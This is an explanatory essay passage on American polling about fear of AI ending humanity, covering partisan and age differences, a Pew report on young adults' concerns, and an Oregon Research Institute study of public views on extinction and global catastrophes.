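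Concern about AI depends on politics much more than it did three years ago. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Liberals may be more concerned because they distrust the president who would have to control AI, just as polls show that Democrats distrust the president with nuclear weapons. They may also have adopted the arguments of politicians they like, while Trump has opposed slowing AI down.

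One result from 2023 is weak evidence that personal control does not calm people. Among Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63 percent were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so general anxiety does not explain the gap. But using a chatbot does not give people control over how companies develop AI. Age could also explain much of the difference if young people use these tools more, since 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and older.

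Pollsters do not seem to have compared concern about AI among people who think its course can be changed and people who think it is inevitable, so it is unclear which group is more concerned. Much of the public's unease also has nothing to do with survival. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, describes young adults' growing concerns about AI's effects on education and the environment.

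### The Oregon project

In May 2025 the Oregon Research Institute (ORI) began a three-year study, funded by the National Science Foundation, of what the public thinks about human extinction and other global catastrophes. ORI's *The End of the World* calls it the first systematic study of the subject and lists supervolcanoes, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, AI and biological weapons among the dangers of interest.

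The researchers plan nationally representative surveys, experiments with different messages, focus groups and interviews. They will ask how great people think the risks are, whether they think action is needed, and whether they would still want it if it took money from other global problems. They will also examine how people's intentions relate to their views of the threat, possible actions and the organizations involved. If the questions about action ask separately what individuals, citizens together and governments can do, the surveys could measure the kinds of perceived control that the extinction polls leave out. The experiments could also test whether telling people that a danger is preventable changes how they respond to it.

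The researchers also suspect that some people are indifferent to human extinction or even welcome it. Such people would report little worry however much control they thought anyone had. If a survey didn't ask about this attitude, analysts could mistake them for people who feel powerless.
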